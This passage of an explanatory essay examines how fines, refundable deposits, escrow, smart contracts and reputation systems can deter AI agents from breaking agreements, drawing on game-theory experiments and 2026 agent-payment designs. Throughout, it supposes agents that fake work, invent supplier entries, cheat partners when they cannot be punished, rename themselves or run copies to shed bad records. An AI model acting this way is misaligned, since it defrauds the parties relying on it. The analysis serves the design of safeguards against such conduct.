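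Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested the disagreement on 90 students. In their first game, each player earned 480 if both chose red, 240 if both chose blue, and nothing if their choices differed. The experimenters divided the game into 4, 8 or 12 parts and set a 90-point fine for the first player to choose red. Each student played 14 times for money, against a new opponent each time.

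With 8 or 12 parts, the fine exceeded the gain per part, so theory predicted that everyone would choose blue throughout. In the last seven games, only about one in thirty of the students' lists were entirely blue. With 4 parts, the fine was too small to guarantee that everyone would choose blue, yet all but one of the thirty lists in the last game were entirely blue. However many parts there were, students typically chose blue for the first three or four and red for any that remained. Dividing the game into more parts therefore reduced the share of parts in which they chose blue.

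The planner in this game wants an outcome that is worse for the players, so students who abandoned the argument together earned more. In a second experiment, blue was better for both players but riskier. With 12 parts, 38% of lists were entirely blue, while with 8 parts there were none left by the last game. Going from 8 parts to 12 helped this time, although 4 parts still did best, at 43%. The second game is closer to the supplier deal, because the long argument leads to the outcome both sides prefer.

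*Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction* (Katok, Sefton and Yavas, 2002) compared a game in which players choose simultaneously with one in which they choose in turn and see each earlier choice. The sequential version, which Jacob Glazer and Motty Perry proposed in 1996, fines the last player to make the unwanted choice, as Matsushima's contract does. The simultaneous game had ten parts and a fine of 50, well above the 20 at stake in each part.

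| | Simultaneous choices | Choices in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Games that reached the predicted outcome | 15% | 10% |
| The same in the first paid round | 0% | 7% |
| The same in the last round | 30% | 18% |
| Lists that passed the first step of the argument | 95% | 98% |

Nearly all players took the first step, and on average they initially took three or four. They took more with experience, and by the last round most of their choices were the intended ones, so limited reasoning may be a problem mainly for beginners. But groups differed widely. In one group with simultaneous choices, 59% of the last seven rounds reached the predicted outcome, while in another none did. Katok and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton in which the mechanism worked better when the same two people played each other repeatedly, as two agents working through a long agreement would.

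No one explained the argument to the players in either experiment. Abreu and Matsushima had suggested that a planner could explain it. Sefton and Yavaş point out that an explanation helps only if each player also believes that it has convinced the others.

### Two rounds instead of twenty

A slight preference for honesty can shorten the chain to two rounds. *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty* (Kartik, Tercieux and Holden, 2013) studies agents who know some fact that a planner needs to learn. One agent's report determines the outcome, while the other's serves only as a check and does not affect that agent's own payoff.

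Suppose agent A has invented its supplier entries, and agent B knows this but cannot prove it. Under their contract, A owes B compensation of 2 for invented entries. The platform asks both agents, separately and at the same time, whether A did the work. A's answer alone decides whether it pays the compensation. If the two answers differ, A also pays a fine of 2.5 to the platform.

| | B reports that A cheated | B reports that A did the work |
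|---|---|---|
| **A admits cheating** | A loses 2, B receives 2 | A loses 4.5, B receives 2 |
| **A denies cheating** | A loses 2.5, B receives 0 | A loses 0, B receives 0 |

B receives the same amount whether it lies or tells the truth, whatever A reports, so even the slightest preference for honesty leads it to tell the truth. This is the first round of dominance. In the second round, A foresees B's truthful report. A would lose 2 by admitting the breach and 2.5 by denying it, so it admits the breach and nobody pays the fine.

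The preference for honesty can be tiny, but the fine has to exceed what A would gain from a successful lie, which is 2 in this example. A platform that can charge only 0.2 could use this method to obtain admissions from agents who would lose less than 0.2 by admitting a breach, and a loss that small would not deter cheating. The mechanism applies to reports about what happened, not to the actions themselves. It can raise the chance q that a breach comes to light, but it cannot raise a cap on the penalty F.

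B must also have nothing at stake in its report. If B competes with A and would profit if A were fined, a slight preference for honesty may not prevent a false accusation. Kartik and colleagues mention two 2008 papers by Matsushima that combine preferences for honesty with small fines. The mechanisms in those papers follow the Abreu–Matsushima approach, so they again require the longer chains of reasoning.

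### How far language models reason

No published experiment appears to have tested language models on the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism or on Matsushima's contracts. The closest evidence comes from *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on four games that require up to ten steps of reasoning about an opponent.

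In one of the games, each player requests between 50 and 70 points and receives them. A player also gets a bonus of 24 points for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. A player who ignores the opponent requests 70. One who expects the opponent to request 70 requests 68, one who expects 68 requests 66, and so on, so each request shows how many steps of reasoning the player took. Zhang and Sarkar altered well-known games or built new ones because a model might remember the solution to a famous game without working it out.

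When the researchers told the models how many steps the opponent would take, three of the four models chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short in the longer chains. All four models were within one step of the right answer in at least 80% of trials in every game. Their mistakes came from taking the wrong number of steps, though the individual steps were usually correct.

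The models did much worse in some games when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves were fairly consistent, accuracy was 81% to 91% in the requesting game but 3% or less in a bargaining game. This matters for the mechanism because an agent's best choice depends on how far it expects the other to reason. In the data example, if an agent expects the other to use the open format for four parts and the closed one afterwards, it earns most by using the open format for five parts and then switching. This brings 8.5, while keeping its promise throughout would bring only 1. Two agents that could each complete all twenty steps may therefore still break the agreement if each doubts that the other can.

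Many models expect other AI systems to reason through many steps. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models play a game in which the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Iterated dominance leads to a guess of 0. Among the 21 models that distinguished between types of opponent, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. The mechanism might therefore work better between AI agents than between an agent and a person. But this game is famous, so the models may have recalled the answer, and a guess of 0 does not show how many steps of reasoning they would trust another agent to complete in an unfamiliar contract.

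Models rarely apply backward induction fully in repeated games without a fine. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games that included ten-round social dilemmas with a known end, where backward induction predicts defection from the start.

| Model | Cooperation before the last round | Cooperation in the last round |
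|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Nearly always in round 1, then declining | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Below 3% in every round | Below 3% |

The models may still be capable of longer reasoning, since a player who expects the other to cooperate until near the end benefits from cooperating for most of the game too. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour fits this explanation, because the model stopped cooperating exactly when it could no longer be punished. The fine in Matsushima's first contract would address this problem by removing the gain from cheating in the last round.

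Smaller models may not react to the last round. In Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), versions of Qwen 2.5 with up to 32 billion parameters contributed to a common pot over several rounds. They contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, but did not cut their contributions in the last round even when told in the prompt that it was the last. Other results on repeated games are less informative about last-round behaviour. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models mostly cooperated through all fifteen rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, but nobody had told them the game would end then.

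A platform could reduce how much the agents must work out or guess about each other. It could explain the mechanism in every agent's instructions and tell each agent that the others received the same explanation. It could also use fewer parts. In the data example, ten parts would keep the chain within the ten steps that Zhang and Sarkar tested, but the fine would have to exceed 1 instead of 0.5.

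## Deposits that are forfeited on breach

A platform may be unable to collect more than 0.2 from an agent that has already cheated, but it can keep a larger deposit that the agent paid beforehand. A deposit can therefore raise the penalty, up to the amount paid in, whereas dividing an agreement into steps makes a small penalty sufficient.

*Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) describes a simple deposit scheme for groups such as countries that want cleaner air but have no world government to fine those that do nothing. Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If anyone refuses, the institution returns all the deposits and the players play the original game without them. If everyone pays, the players who then contribute their agreed share get their deposits back, and the others lose theirs.

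Suppose both agents in the supplier deal pay a deposit of 1.1. Against an honest partner, cheating brings 3 − 1.1 = 1.9, while cooperating brings 2. Against a partner who cheats, cheating brings −0.1, while cooperating brings 0. Cooperating is therefore dominant. The deposit only has to exceed the gain from cheating, which is 1.

Agents also have a reason to pay the deposit. If the other agent pays, paying raises an agent's earnings from 1 to 2. If the other refuses, the agent gets its deposit back and earns 1 either way. Both refusing is still an equilibrium, because neither agent can start the scheme alone. This equilibrium is harder to leave if the institution keeps a small fee, because an agent that pays alone then loses the fee.

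An institution that holds deposits never has to pursue anyone for money and only has to resist demands to return them. Gerber and Wichardt add that it can put the burden of proof on the player. An agent that cannot prove it did the work then loses its deposit, whereas with fines, an agent goes unpunished if nobody can prove its breach.

The scheme requires agents to fund the deposit and the work at the same time. Vetting half the supplier list costs 3, so with a deposit of 1 an agent needs 4. An agent with only 2 could promise to vet a quarter of the list, which would cost 1.5 and require a deposit of 0.5. Once it had its deposit back and new funds for the fees, it could do the same for the next quarter. Gerber and Wichardt suggest such increments for players with tight budgets.

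### Paying in a little at a time

Salizzoni and colleagues spread the deposit over a longer agreement with a known end. Before play begins, an intermediary announces how much each agent may deposit in each round and how it will calculate refunds. Each round then has three steps:

1. All agents choose their actions at the same time.
2. They see what everyone did and receive their payoffs for the round.
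3. Each agent decides whether to pay its deposit for the round, and everyone sees who paid.

After the last round, the intermediary pays the refunds. An agent's total payoff over T rounds is

U = Σ δ^(t−1) (r_t − p_t d_t) + δ^(T−1) w,

where the sum runs over rounds t = 1 to T. Here r_t is the agent's payoff from round t, d_t is the deposit for that round, p_t is 1 if the agent pays it and 0 if not, and w is the final refund. The *discount factor* δ is the weight an agent gives to the next round. With δ = 0.9, receiving 1 in the next round is worth as much as receiving 0.9 now.

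No agent's refund may exceed the sum of its own deposits:

w ≤ Σ p_t d_t.

The intermediary therefore needs no outside money, and no agent's refund comes out of another's deposits.

In the equilibrium, agents cooperate and pay their deposits as long as everyone has done so. Once anyone cheats or skips a deposit, they all cheat and stop paying. The first agent to cheat or skip a deposit loses everything it has paid in, while the others get their deposits back. Matsushima's contract instead fines the last agent to do so. Agents pay voluntarily because skipping a payment ends cooperation and forfeits their earlier deposits.

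This does not work for two rounds of the running example. An agent will cheat in round 2 unless it has deposited at least 1 after round 1. But an agent that cheats in round 1 has not deposited anything yet. It gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in the next round, which counts for slightly less. It also avoids tying up a deposit. Cheating in round 1 is therefore profitable for any δ below 1.

Three rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.75. With δ = 0.9, the cheapest schedule is a deposit of 0.2 after round 1, a deposit of 0.8 after round 2, and a refund of 1 at the end. The table shows the value an agent can expect from each round onwards, as of that round.

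| Round | Already deposited | Cooperating to the end | Cheating now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.31 | 4.71 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The ties in rounds 2 and 3 are fragile, because an agent that slightly misjudges its payoffs might cheat. To make cooperating better than cheating by at least 0.1 in every round, the deposits would have to be 0.31 and 0.79. Salizzoni and colleagues note that such a safety margin generally requires earlier payments.

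They also prove that no schedule can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma if the final refund is smaller than the gain from cheating in the last round. In the running example, that refund must be at least 1, whatever the discount factor and however long the agreement. Agents still need a stake that large, but the scheme lets them build it up gradually. An agent that can spare 0.2 per round can build up a stake of 1 in five rounds and be trusted in the sixth.

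### The cost of waiting for the refund

Deposits in this model earn no interest, so an agent loses some value by waiting for the refund. Suppose it pays the same deposit d in every round. The later payments count for less and less at the start, so the present value of all the payments together never exceeds d/(1 − δ). The total paid in, meanwhile, grows by d every round. With d = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, the figures are:

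| Rounds | Total paid in | Present value of the payments at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.50 |

In a very long agreement, the refund is so distant that it is worth almost nothing at the start. The agent still accepts the scheme because it earns 1 more per round from cooperation than from mutual cheating, and these gains have a present value of nearly 10. The refund matters more as the end approaches and there is less future cooperation left to lose.

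Early deposits are the most expensive because the agent waits longest to get them back. A unit paid in round t costs δ^(t−1) − δ^(T−1) in present value. The next table compares three ways to build up a stake of 1 before the last of ten rounds, again with δ = 0.9.

| Schedule | Cost to each agent in present value |
|---|---|
| 1 in round 1 | 0.61 |
| 1/9 in each of rounds 1 to 9 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 in round 8 and 0.8 in round 9 | 0.05 |

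All three support cooperation. In the first seven rounds, the prospect of losing future cooperation is enough to deter cheating, so the deposit isn't needed during those rounds.

A bond paid before the first round has an advantage in short agreements, though, because it is already at stake when the agents first act. In the two-round example, a bond of 1 paid in advance would work. An agent that cheated in round 1 would gain 1 but lose cooperation and a refund worth 0.9 each. The bond would cost an agent that kept the agreement 0.1 in present value. For a one-off deal, payment in advance is the only option.

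### Which outcomes the theorem covers

The main theorem of Salizzoni and colleagues covers sequences of actions that agents could sustain in a game that goes on forever by threatening to punish anyone who departs. The punishment is that everyone switches permanently to the one-round Nash equilibrium that is worst for that agent. At every point in the sequence, departing must leave an agent worse off by at least some fixed positive amount. For each such sequence, there is a number of rounds T* such that, if the game instead has a known end and lasts at least T* rounds, some schedule of deposits and refunds makes following the sequence to the end a subgame perfect equilibrium.

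If agents are patient enough, this covers every feasible combination of average payoffs in which each agent gets strictly more than in its worst one-round equilibrium. In the running example, both agents must average more than 1. For instance, they could agree that one defects in three rounds out of ten while the other always cooperates, giving averages of about 2.3 and 1.4.

Mutual cooperation requires patient agents, with δ above 0.5 in the running example. A less patient agent would cheat in round 1, before it had deposited anything, and a longer agreement would not change that.

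The theorem's guarantee can require a very long agreement. With δ = 0.9, the formulas in the proof give T* = 1,185 rounds for the running example, although three are enough. The proof uses equal deposits and generous bounds to cover every game at once. When Salizzoni and colleagues calculated the cheapest schedule for each game, most of the prisoner's dilemmas they took from earlier studies needed only two or three rounds.

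The theorem's scheme also has a bad equilibrium. If each agent expects the other to pay no deposits and to cheat from the start, neither gains by behaving differently. Agents therefore still have to coordinate on using the scheme, as they do with Gerber and Wichardt's.

With more than two agents, ending all cooperation after one breach punishes many who did nothing wrong. Salizzoni and colleagues therefore tried milder punishments in a game with eight players, ten rounds and δ = 0.95. In each round, a player contributes 1 or nothing to a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor λ and divided equally. If λ = 4, each player earns 3 when all contribute, and a player earns 0.5 more by withholding.

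After a breach, the cheat never contributes again, while k of the other seven players keep contributing to avoid losing their own deposits. With λ = 4 and k = 4, the group still earns 12 per round, whereas it would earn nothing if everyone stopped contributing. But the cheat gets 2 per round without contributing. Salizzoni and colleagues find that the final refund needed to prevent breaches rises with k and falls with λ. If six players kept contributing, the cheat would get 3 per round, as much as before the breach, so only the loss of its deposit would deter it.

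The intermediary, instead of the agents, now has to make a binding commitment. It must see every action and payment, keep the money safe, stay solvent and follow the refund rule announced at the start. It cannot apply that rule if it cannot tell vetted entries from invented ones.

### Deposits for climate treaties

Researchers first developed many of these ideas for environmental agreements, where no authority can fine a country that breaks its word. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed deposits for a successor to the Kyoto Protocol in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (2012). Each country would deposit a significant sum when it ratified the treaty and add to it every year until the period covered by its emissions target began. Countries that met their targets would get their full deposits back, and the others would lose some or all of theirs.

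Hovi and colleagues recommend a deposit at least as large as the country's cost of cutting emissions. This is more than the country would gain from breach, because it also benefits from its own cuts. In the supplier deal, the corresponding deposit would be 3, the full cost of vetting, instead of 1. The larger deposit would also deter an agent that gets no benefit from its own work. *Effective climate agreement not likely* (Amundsen, Lie and colleagues, 2014), an account of the project, adds that countries would earn interest on their deposits, which would offset the cost of waiting.

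Hovi nevertheless considered the plan politically infeasible. UN climate negotiations work by consensus, and a country that expects to miss its target has a strong incentive to block a system that would punish it. Platforms for AI agents are in a better position because they can require a deposit for entry. But an agent that plans to cheat can still use a platform that doesn't require one.

Laboratory experiments suggest that deposits work better when an agreement requires everyone to join. In Cherry and McEvoy (2013), *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, groups using deposits achieved nearly full efficiency when the agreement took effect only if everyone joined. Deposits were far less effective, and sometimes disruptive, when some players could stay out. A player who stays out benefits from the others' contributions without risking a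 deposit.

Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found in *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* that deposits too small to deter cheating can also help people cooperate. They think that paying the deposit helps players coordinate. The daycare fine, by contrast, made parents less punctual. One possible reason for the difference is that players who voluntarily pay a deposit show the others that they intend to cooperate, which they can't show by being subject to an imposed fine. It is uncertain whether language models would respond the same way, and Salizzoni and colleagues leave the behaviour of real agents under their scheme to future work.

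### Agents with little money

An agent that can afford a deposit of 1 for one deal may not be able to afford it for fifty deals at once. Deposits could shut out honest agents with small budgets, and the agents that could pay most easily would not necessarily be the most reliable.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for deciding how much economic freedom to give AI agents, suggests bonds made up of computing resources. An agent would deposit hours on specialised processors or prepaid credits for running a model, and lose them if it violated a contract. This could suit an agent whose owner has bought computing time in advance but gives it no cash.

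An agent's own pay can also serve as its deposit. Suppose a client puts a fee of 5 in escrow for work that costs the provider 3, and an evaluator detects fake work with probability q. A provider that fakes the work saves 3 and loses the fee of 5 with probability q, so faking is unprofitable if q is at least 60%. If the provider also posts a bond of 5, it can lose 10, and a detection rate of 30% is enough. The condition is again qF ≥ g, where F is the fee plus the bond. Escrow alone therefore penalizes faking substantially without requiring the provider to have any money. It helps less in the original supplier deal, where the agents exchange work and neither pays the other.

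A larger deposit also makes wrongful confiscation more expensive for honest agents. If the deposit is 1 and the intermediary wrongly confiscates it in 5% of deals, an honest agent loses 0.05 per deal on average.

### Who gets a forfeited deposit

In theory, the destination of a forfeited deposit makes no difference to the agent that cheated. Salizzoni and colleagues allow the intermediary to keep the money or divide it among the other agents. In practice, an intermediary that keeps forfeited deposits profits from declaring breaches, including ones that didn't happen. If the money goes to the victim, a party to a deal can gain by falsely accusing the other. Destroying the money removes both incentives but leaves the victim uncompensated.

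Developers of payment systems for AI agents disagree about who should receive a forfeited deposit. The company Moonbeam argues in *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) that the money should go to the harmed party, up to the amount of damage established by an adjudicator. Buyers could then deal more safely with unknown sellers. The rules of *PACT* (2026), a draft protocol hosted by the internet standards body IETF, changed in the same direction. The first version gave a defrauded buyer nothing from the seller's bond, while the revised version compensates the buyer before any bounty is paid or any money is destroyed.

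Moonbeam's cap prevents a real victim from profiting, but a buyer can still claim damage that never occurred. Compensation therefore makes sense only if the adjudicator can check the facts independently of both parties.

### Smart contracts as intermediaries

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. *The Agent Economy* (2026) presents it as a substitute for courts, which cannot hear a case against an AI agent. In its example, one agent hires another for a computing task and deposits the payment in a smart contract. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it completed the task, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money.

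Holding the deposits in a smart contract removes the risk that an intermediary will change the refund rule or steal the deposits, provided nobody can alter the contract. But it works best for tasks whose completion a program can verify. A program cannot verify whether a supplier is reliable, so somebody outside the contract has to judge the work.

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, drew on several years of experience with blockchains to warn researchers that whoever operates a commitment device may act in their own interest. For example, the operators who order transactions on a blockchain can see what others are about to do and insert their own transactions first. They also warned that agents may feed false information into a contract, which then applies its rules to that information.

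Sun and colleagues distinguish commitments that cryptography makes impossible to break from those enforced by monitoring and penalties. Most systems in use at the time relied on penalties because cryptographic proofs required a lot of computation. Proofs for small neural networks, for example, made the networks run 10 to 20 times slower. But penalties can fail when the gain from breach is occasionally very large. A deposit of 1.1 that deters cheating on ordinary lists is too small when an agent could gain 1,000. Sun and colleagues cite losses of $20 million from attacks that exploited unequal payoffs of this kind.

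### Schemes for AI agents in 2026

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for agent jobs on Ethereum, does not require a bond from the provider, though developers can add one through optional extensions. The client may also be the evaluator, which decides whether the provider is paid, and can then reject good work and recover its money. If the evaluator does nothing before the job expires, anyone can trigger a refund to the client, leaving the provider unpaid.

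Evaluators could post deposits too. A developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion forum describes a system that assigns evaluators partly at random and takes money from those who judge badly, and points out that this loss must exceed the gain from corruption. The same condition applies to agents. However, when the developers put an updated version on a test network, they announced in the same forum that evaluators did not need to post a deposit for now.

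MontrealAI's *ASI Access* describes a job market on the main Ethereum network in which agents themselves pay a bond when they apply for a job. The contract calculates the amount from the job's pay and duration, and the agent gets the bond back if the job is settled in its favour. Validators who vote on the quality of the work also post bonds and can lose part of them if the outcome goes against their vote. This gives them a reason to examine the work, but also to vote as they expect the others to.

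People still hold considerable power in this system. Moderators can settle disputes, and the contract's owner appoints the moderators and can pause operations. The bonds are held in the project's own token, so the penalty weakens if the token's price falls. It is unclear how much work agents do on the system.

In *Bazaar* (2026), a demonstration built for a programming contest in June, AI services post bonds in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. An agent buys from them for less than a cent per call and grades each result. If a service delivers too little, the contract automatically takes money from its bond and refunds the buyer. However, the penalty depends on the grade given by the buyer's agent, which has a financial interest in giving a bad one.

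Moonbeam plans a stricter rule that requires providers to deposit more than the job is worth, but it had not deployed its escrow contracts as of September 2026. Salizzoni and colleagues propose building up a refundable deposit over a series of deals, which none of these designs does.

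## Repeated dealings and reputation as an added penalty

An agent that cannot afford a deposit can still lose future business by cheating, if it expects more deals. The partner it cheats can refuse to deal with it again, and so can strangers who learn of the breach. This threat requires no money in advance, and when added to a fine of 0.2, it can be enough to deter cheating.

Suppose the two supplier agents work through one list after another, and after each list another follows with probability δ. Both keep their promises until one of them cheats. From then on they promise nothing and cheat on every list. The first agent to cheat gains 1 on the current list, pays F, and then earns 1 instead of 2 on every later list. The expected number of later lists is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is therefore at least as good as breaking it when

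F + δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

The fine and the lost future cooperation simply add up, and their sum must match the gain from one breach. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (1 − F)/(2 − F).

| Fine | Lowest δ at which keeping the promise is an equilibrium | Expected number of later lists at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The threat is credible because mutual cheating is an equilibrium for each list on its own when F is below 1. For the same reason, both agents could still cheat from the start even when they deal repeatedly. If the partner notices every breach but the platform can prove only some, the expected fine qF replaces F.

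A fine of 0.2 deters cheating as much as the loss of a fifth of an expected future list. It changes whether partners cooperate only if δ lies between 0.44 and 0.50. Partners who expect nine more lists (δ = 0.9) would cooperate without the fine, but it still allows them to punish less harshly. If they stop cooperating for just one list after a breach, the cheater loses 0.9 on average, which is less than it gained. The fine raises that loss to 1.1, which is enough to deter cheating. Without the fine, they would have to stop cooperating for two lists.

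### A known last deal

Suppose both agents know that list 10 is the last. Only the fine deters cheating on that list, and a fine of 0.2 still leaves a gain of 0.8. Both agents therefore cheat on list 10 and, reasoning backwards, on every earlier list too. Raising the fine to 0.9 would not change this, but a fine slightly above 1 would prevent cheating on all ten lists.

A platform can avoid this by ending agreements at random, so that neither agent knows which list will be the last. But one agent may know more than the other about when the agreement will end. If an owner plans to switch its agent off on Friday, the agent knows there will be no more lists after that, while its partner may still expect nine.

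A deposit of at least 1 that is still at stake on the last list would deter this, and so would a name that the owner can sell. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions a model by Steven Tadelis in which people who can privately sell their names when they leave have a reason to behave well until then. With a fine of 0.2, a clean name would have to sell for at least 0.8 more than a tarnished one. Xiong and colleagues describe identities in the ERC-8004 registry as transferable tokens, so such sales are technically possible for AI agents. But an agent that intends to cheat can also buy a clean record.

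### What strangers need to know

When agents change partners, the victim of a breach may never meet the cheat again, so strangers must punish the cheat instead. In Friedman and Resnick's model, agents meet at random and play the running example (with every payoff lowered by 1, which doesn't affect incentives). If nobody can change names and everyone can see the full history, the following rule supports cooperation. Agents cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in their last deal, and cheat anyone who broke it. To return to good standing, an agent that broke the rule must cooperate in its next deal while its partner cheats it.

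The offender gets 0 instead of 2 in its next deal, so the rule deters breaches when F + 2δ ≥ 1. Without a fine, δ must be at least 0.5, the same as for fixed partners. With a fine of 0.2 for offenders, a δ of 0.4 is enough.

The rule works only if records distinguish a breach from a punishment. Suppose agent A cheats somebody, and agent C then meets A and cheats it, following the rule. If C's next partner sees only that C cheated, C looks like an offender. C would then do better not to punish A, and if every agent reasons this way, A goes unpunished.

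Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, find that records can support cooperation if they show only what each agent did and what its partner did in the same deal. Agents in good standing cooperate with each other, and both sides cheat whenever either is in bad standing. An agent in good standing that cheats a partner in bad standing keeps its standing, because its record shows that the partner cheated too. Nobody needs to look up the partner's earlier partners. Full cooperation is possible if agents stay in the market for a long time and records contain few errors.

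Cooperation is harder to sustain if a record shows only an agent's own actions. Clark and colleagues require equilibria to be strict, meaning that any deviation makes an agent worse off, and rule out those in which two partners settle for one outcome when both prefer another available one. Under these conditions, cooperation is possible only if an agent gains more by cheating against a cheat than against a cooperator, and not always even then. In the running example, an agent gains 1 by cheating against either, so everyone always cheats.

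### Seeing only a few past actions

An agent often knows little about a stranger. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study a very large population in which each agent sees a few of its partner's past actions, drawn at random. They add a small number of agents who follow fixed habits whether or not these are profitable, and look for cooperation that survives when such agents are present.

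The result depends on whether g, the gain from cheating a partner who cooperates, is larger or smaller than l, the gain from cheating a partner who also cheats. If g is larger, the only equilibrium that survives is one in which everyone cheats, however many past actions agents see. Cheating is then most profitable against partners with clean records, because they are likely to cooperate. An agent that always cheats therefore gets no worse treatment than one that sometimes cooperates, and it also gains from every breach.

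If g is smaller than l and agents see at least two past actions, cooperation can survive. Agents cooperate with a partner if they see no breach and cheat it if they see two or more. If they see exactly one, some cheat and others cooperate. This mixture is necessary because if nobody reacted to a single breach, agents could cheat occasionally at almost no risk. If everybody reacted and agents saw two actions each, every breach would appear in two later samples on average and provoke two more breaches, so cheating would spread.

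The running example, with g = l = 1, is on the borderline. Heller and Mohlin note that cooperation is still an equilibrium there, but that only universal cheating is evolutionarily stable.

Even a tiny fine can move the supplier deal to the favourable side, but only if an agent pays it solely for cheating a partner that cooperated, and the platform keeps the money. If only an agent that kept its own side may complain, two agents that cheat each other pay nothing. A fine of 0.2 then lowers g to 0.8 and leaves l at 1. If the victim received the fine, l would also fall to 0.8, because an agent facing a cheat would get 0.2 by cooperating. l would also fall to 0.8 if both agents paid when both cheated. Who receives the fine therefore matters here, although it did not affect the threshold in a single deal.

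The incentives are weak, however. Suppose that agents see two past actions and that the few agents with fixed habits choose at random. Heller and Mohlin's equations then imply that about 21% of the other agents cheat a partner when they see one breach. Each breach appears in two later samples on average, and each reaction to it lowers the offender's payoff by 2, so the expected loss from a breach is about 0.83. Cheating gains 0.80 against a partner with no visible breach and 0.90 against one with two. Agents therefore do better to cooperate with the first partner and cheat the second, but only by 0.03 and 0.07. With a fine of 0.02, these margins would be about a tenth as large. An agent that slightly misjudges its payoffs could easily make the wrong choice.

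Heller and Mohlin also compare what agents might learn about each past deal. In the table, agents see at least two past deals, and mutual cooperation is worth 1 more to each agent than mutual cheating.

| What an agent sees of each past deal | Cooperation can survive if |
|---|---|
| The partner's action | g < l |
| Only whether both sides cooperated | g < (l + 1)/2 |
| Both sides' actions | g < (l + 1)/2 |
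| The partner's action, but only if the other side cooperated | Always |

The second row covers a market in which each side blames the other and nobody can tell who cheated. A breach then damages the victim's record too, so cheating spreads if agents react to conflicts too often. The running example is again on the borderline, but this time any fine below 1 makes cooperation possible, whoever receives the money.

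The last row has the best result, although it reveals less than the third. If the record omits how an agent treated cheats, the agent can punish them without damaging its own reputation. A platform could therefore improve its ratings by leaving out every deal in which the other side cheated, provided it can identify those deals.

### New names and deleted reviews

A damaged reputation deters an agent only if the agent cannot get rid of it. In Friedman and Resnick's model, an agent that can change its name for free can cheat, return under a new name and be trusted as much as any newcomer. The community could deter this by ending all cooperation after any breach, but then a single mistake or malicious agent would deprive everyone of its benefits.

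The community can also discourage renaming by treating newcomers worse. Newcomers cooperate with everyone, but established agents sometimes cheat them. An agent that drops its name becomes a newcomer again. In a large population with δ = 0.9, established agents must cheat newcomers 58% of the time to make renaming unprofitable. Agents stay for ten deals on average, and over that time each loses about 0.53 compared with full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where mistakes occasionally happen, no equilibrium does noticeably better. A fine of 0.2 would reduce the required cheating rate from 58% to 47%, if the platform could collect it before the agent disappeared.

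An entry fee for each new name can replace the dues, but the same fee has to work for owners with very different budgets. Suppose a unit of money is worth 1 to a poor owner and 0.01 to a rich one. If the rich owner's agent can gain 1 by cheating and renaming itself, the fee must exceed 100 units of money to deter it. The poor owner gains only about 10 from joining, so they stay out.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a certificate that each person can obtain only once per market. The issuer checks that the applicant has not received one before, then signs the applicant's new name using a blind signature, a cryptographic method that hides the name from the issuer. Other participants can then trust newcomers who have a certificate without learning who they are.

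An agent may also be able to delete individual bad reviews. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, find that no strict equilibrium supports cooperation if players can erase their records. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies players who decide after each deal whether to keep the new entry, and finds that those who stay in the market long enough almost always cheat. A player who can delete bad entries is never hurt by a new entry, so a long good record eventually brings nearly the best treatment available. Another good entry then adds almost nothing, so the player has no reason to earn it.

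Players who stay for an intermediate time can sustain some cooperation if g is larger than l, but none if l is larger than g. This result counts only equilibria that survive small private differences in payoffs. The fine on lone cheats that helped in Heller and Mohlin's model would therefore do harm here, because it lowers g. Before relying on such a fine, a platform should make sure agents cannot delete reviews. ERC-8004 partly does this, because a client that withdraws its feedback leaves a visible trace.

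### Copies, restarts and false witnesses

An AI agent can change its name as easily as the people in Friedman and Resnick's model can, and its owner can run many copies under different names. If one copy cheats, the others keep their clean records, so the owner loses only a fraction of its future business. Registering many names at once is already common. Xiong and colleagues found that almost half of the agents registered on Ethereum (15,607) arrived in 446 batches.

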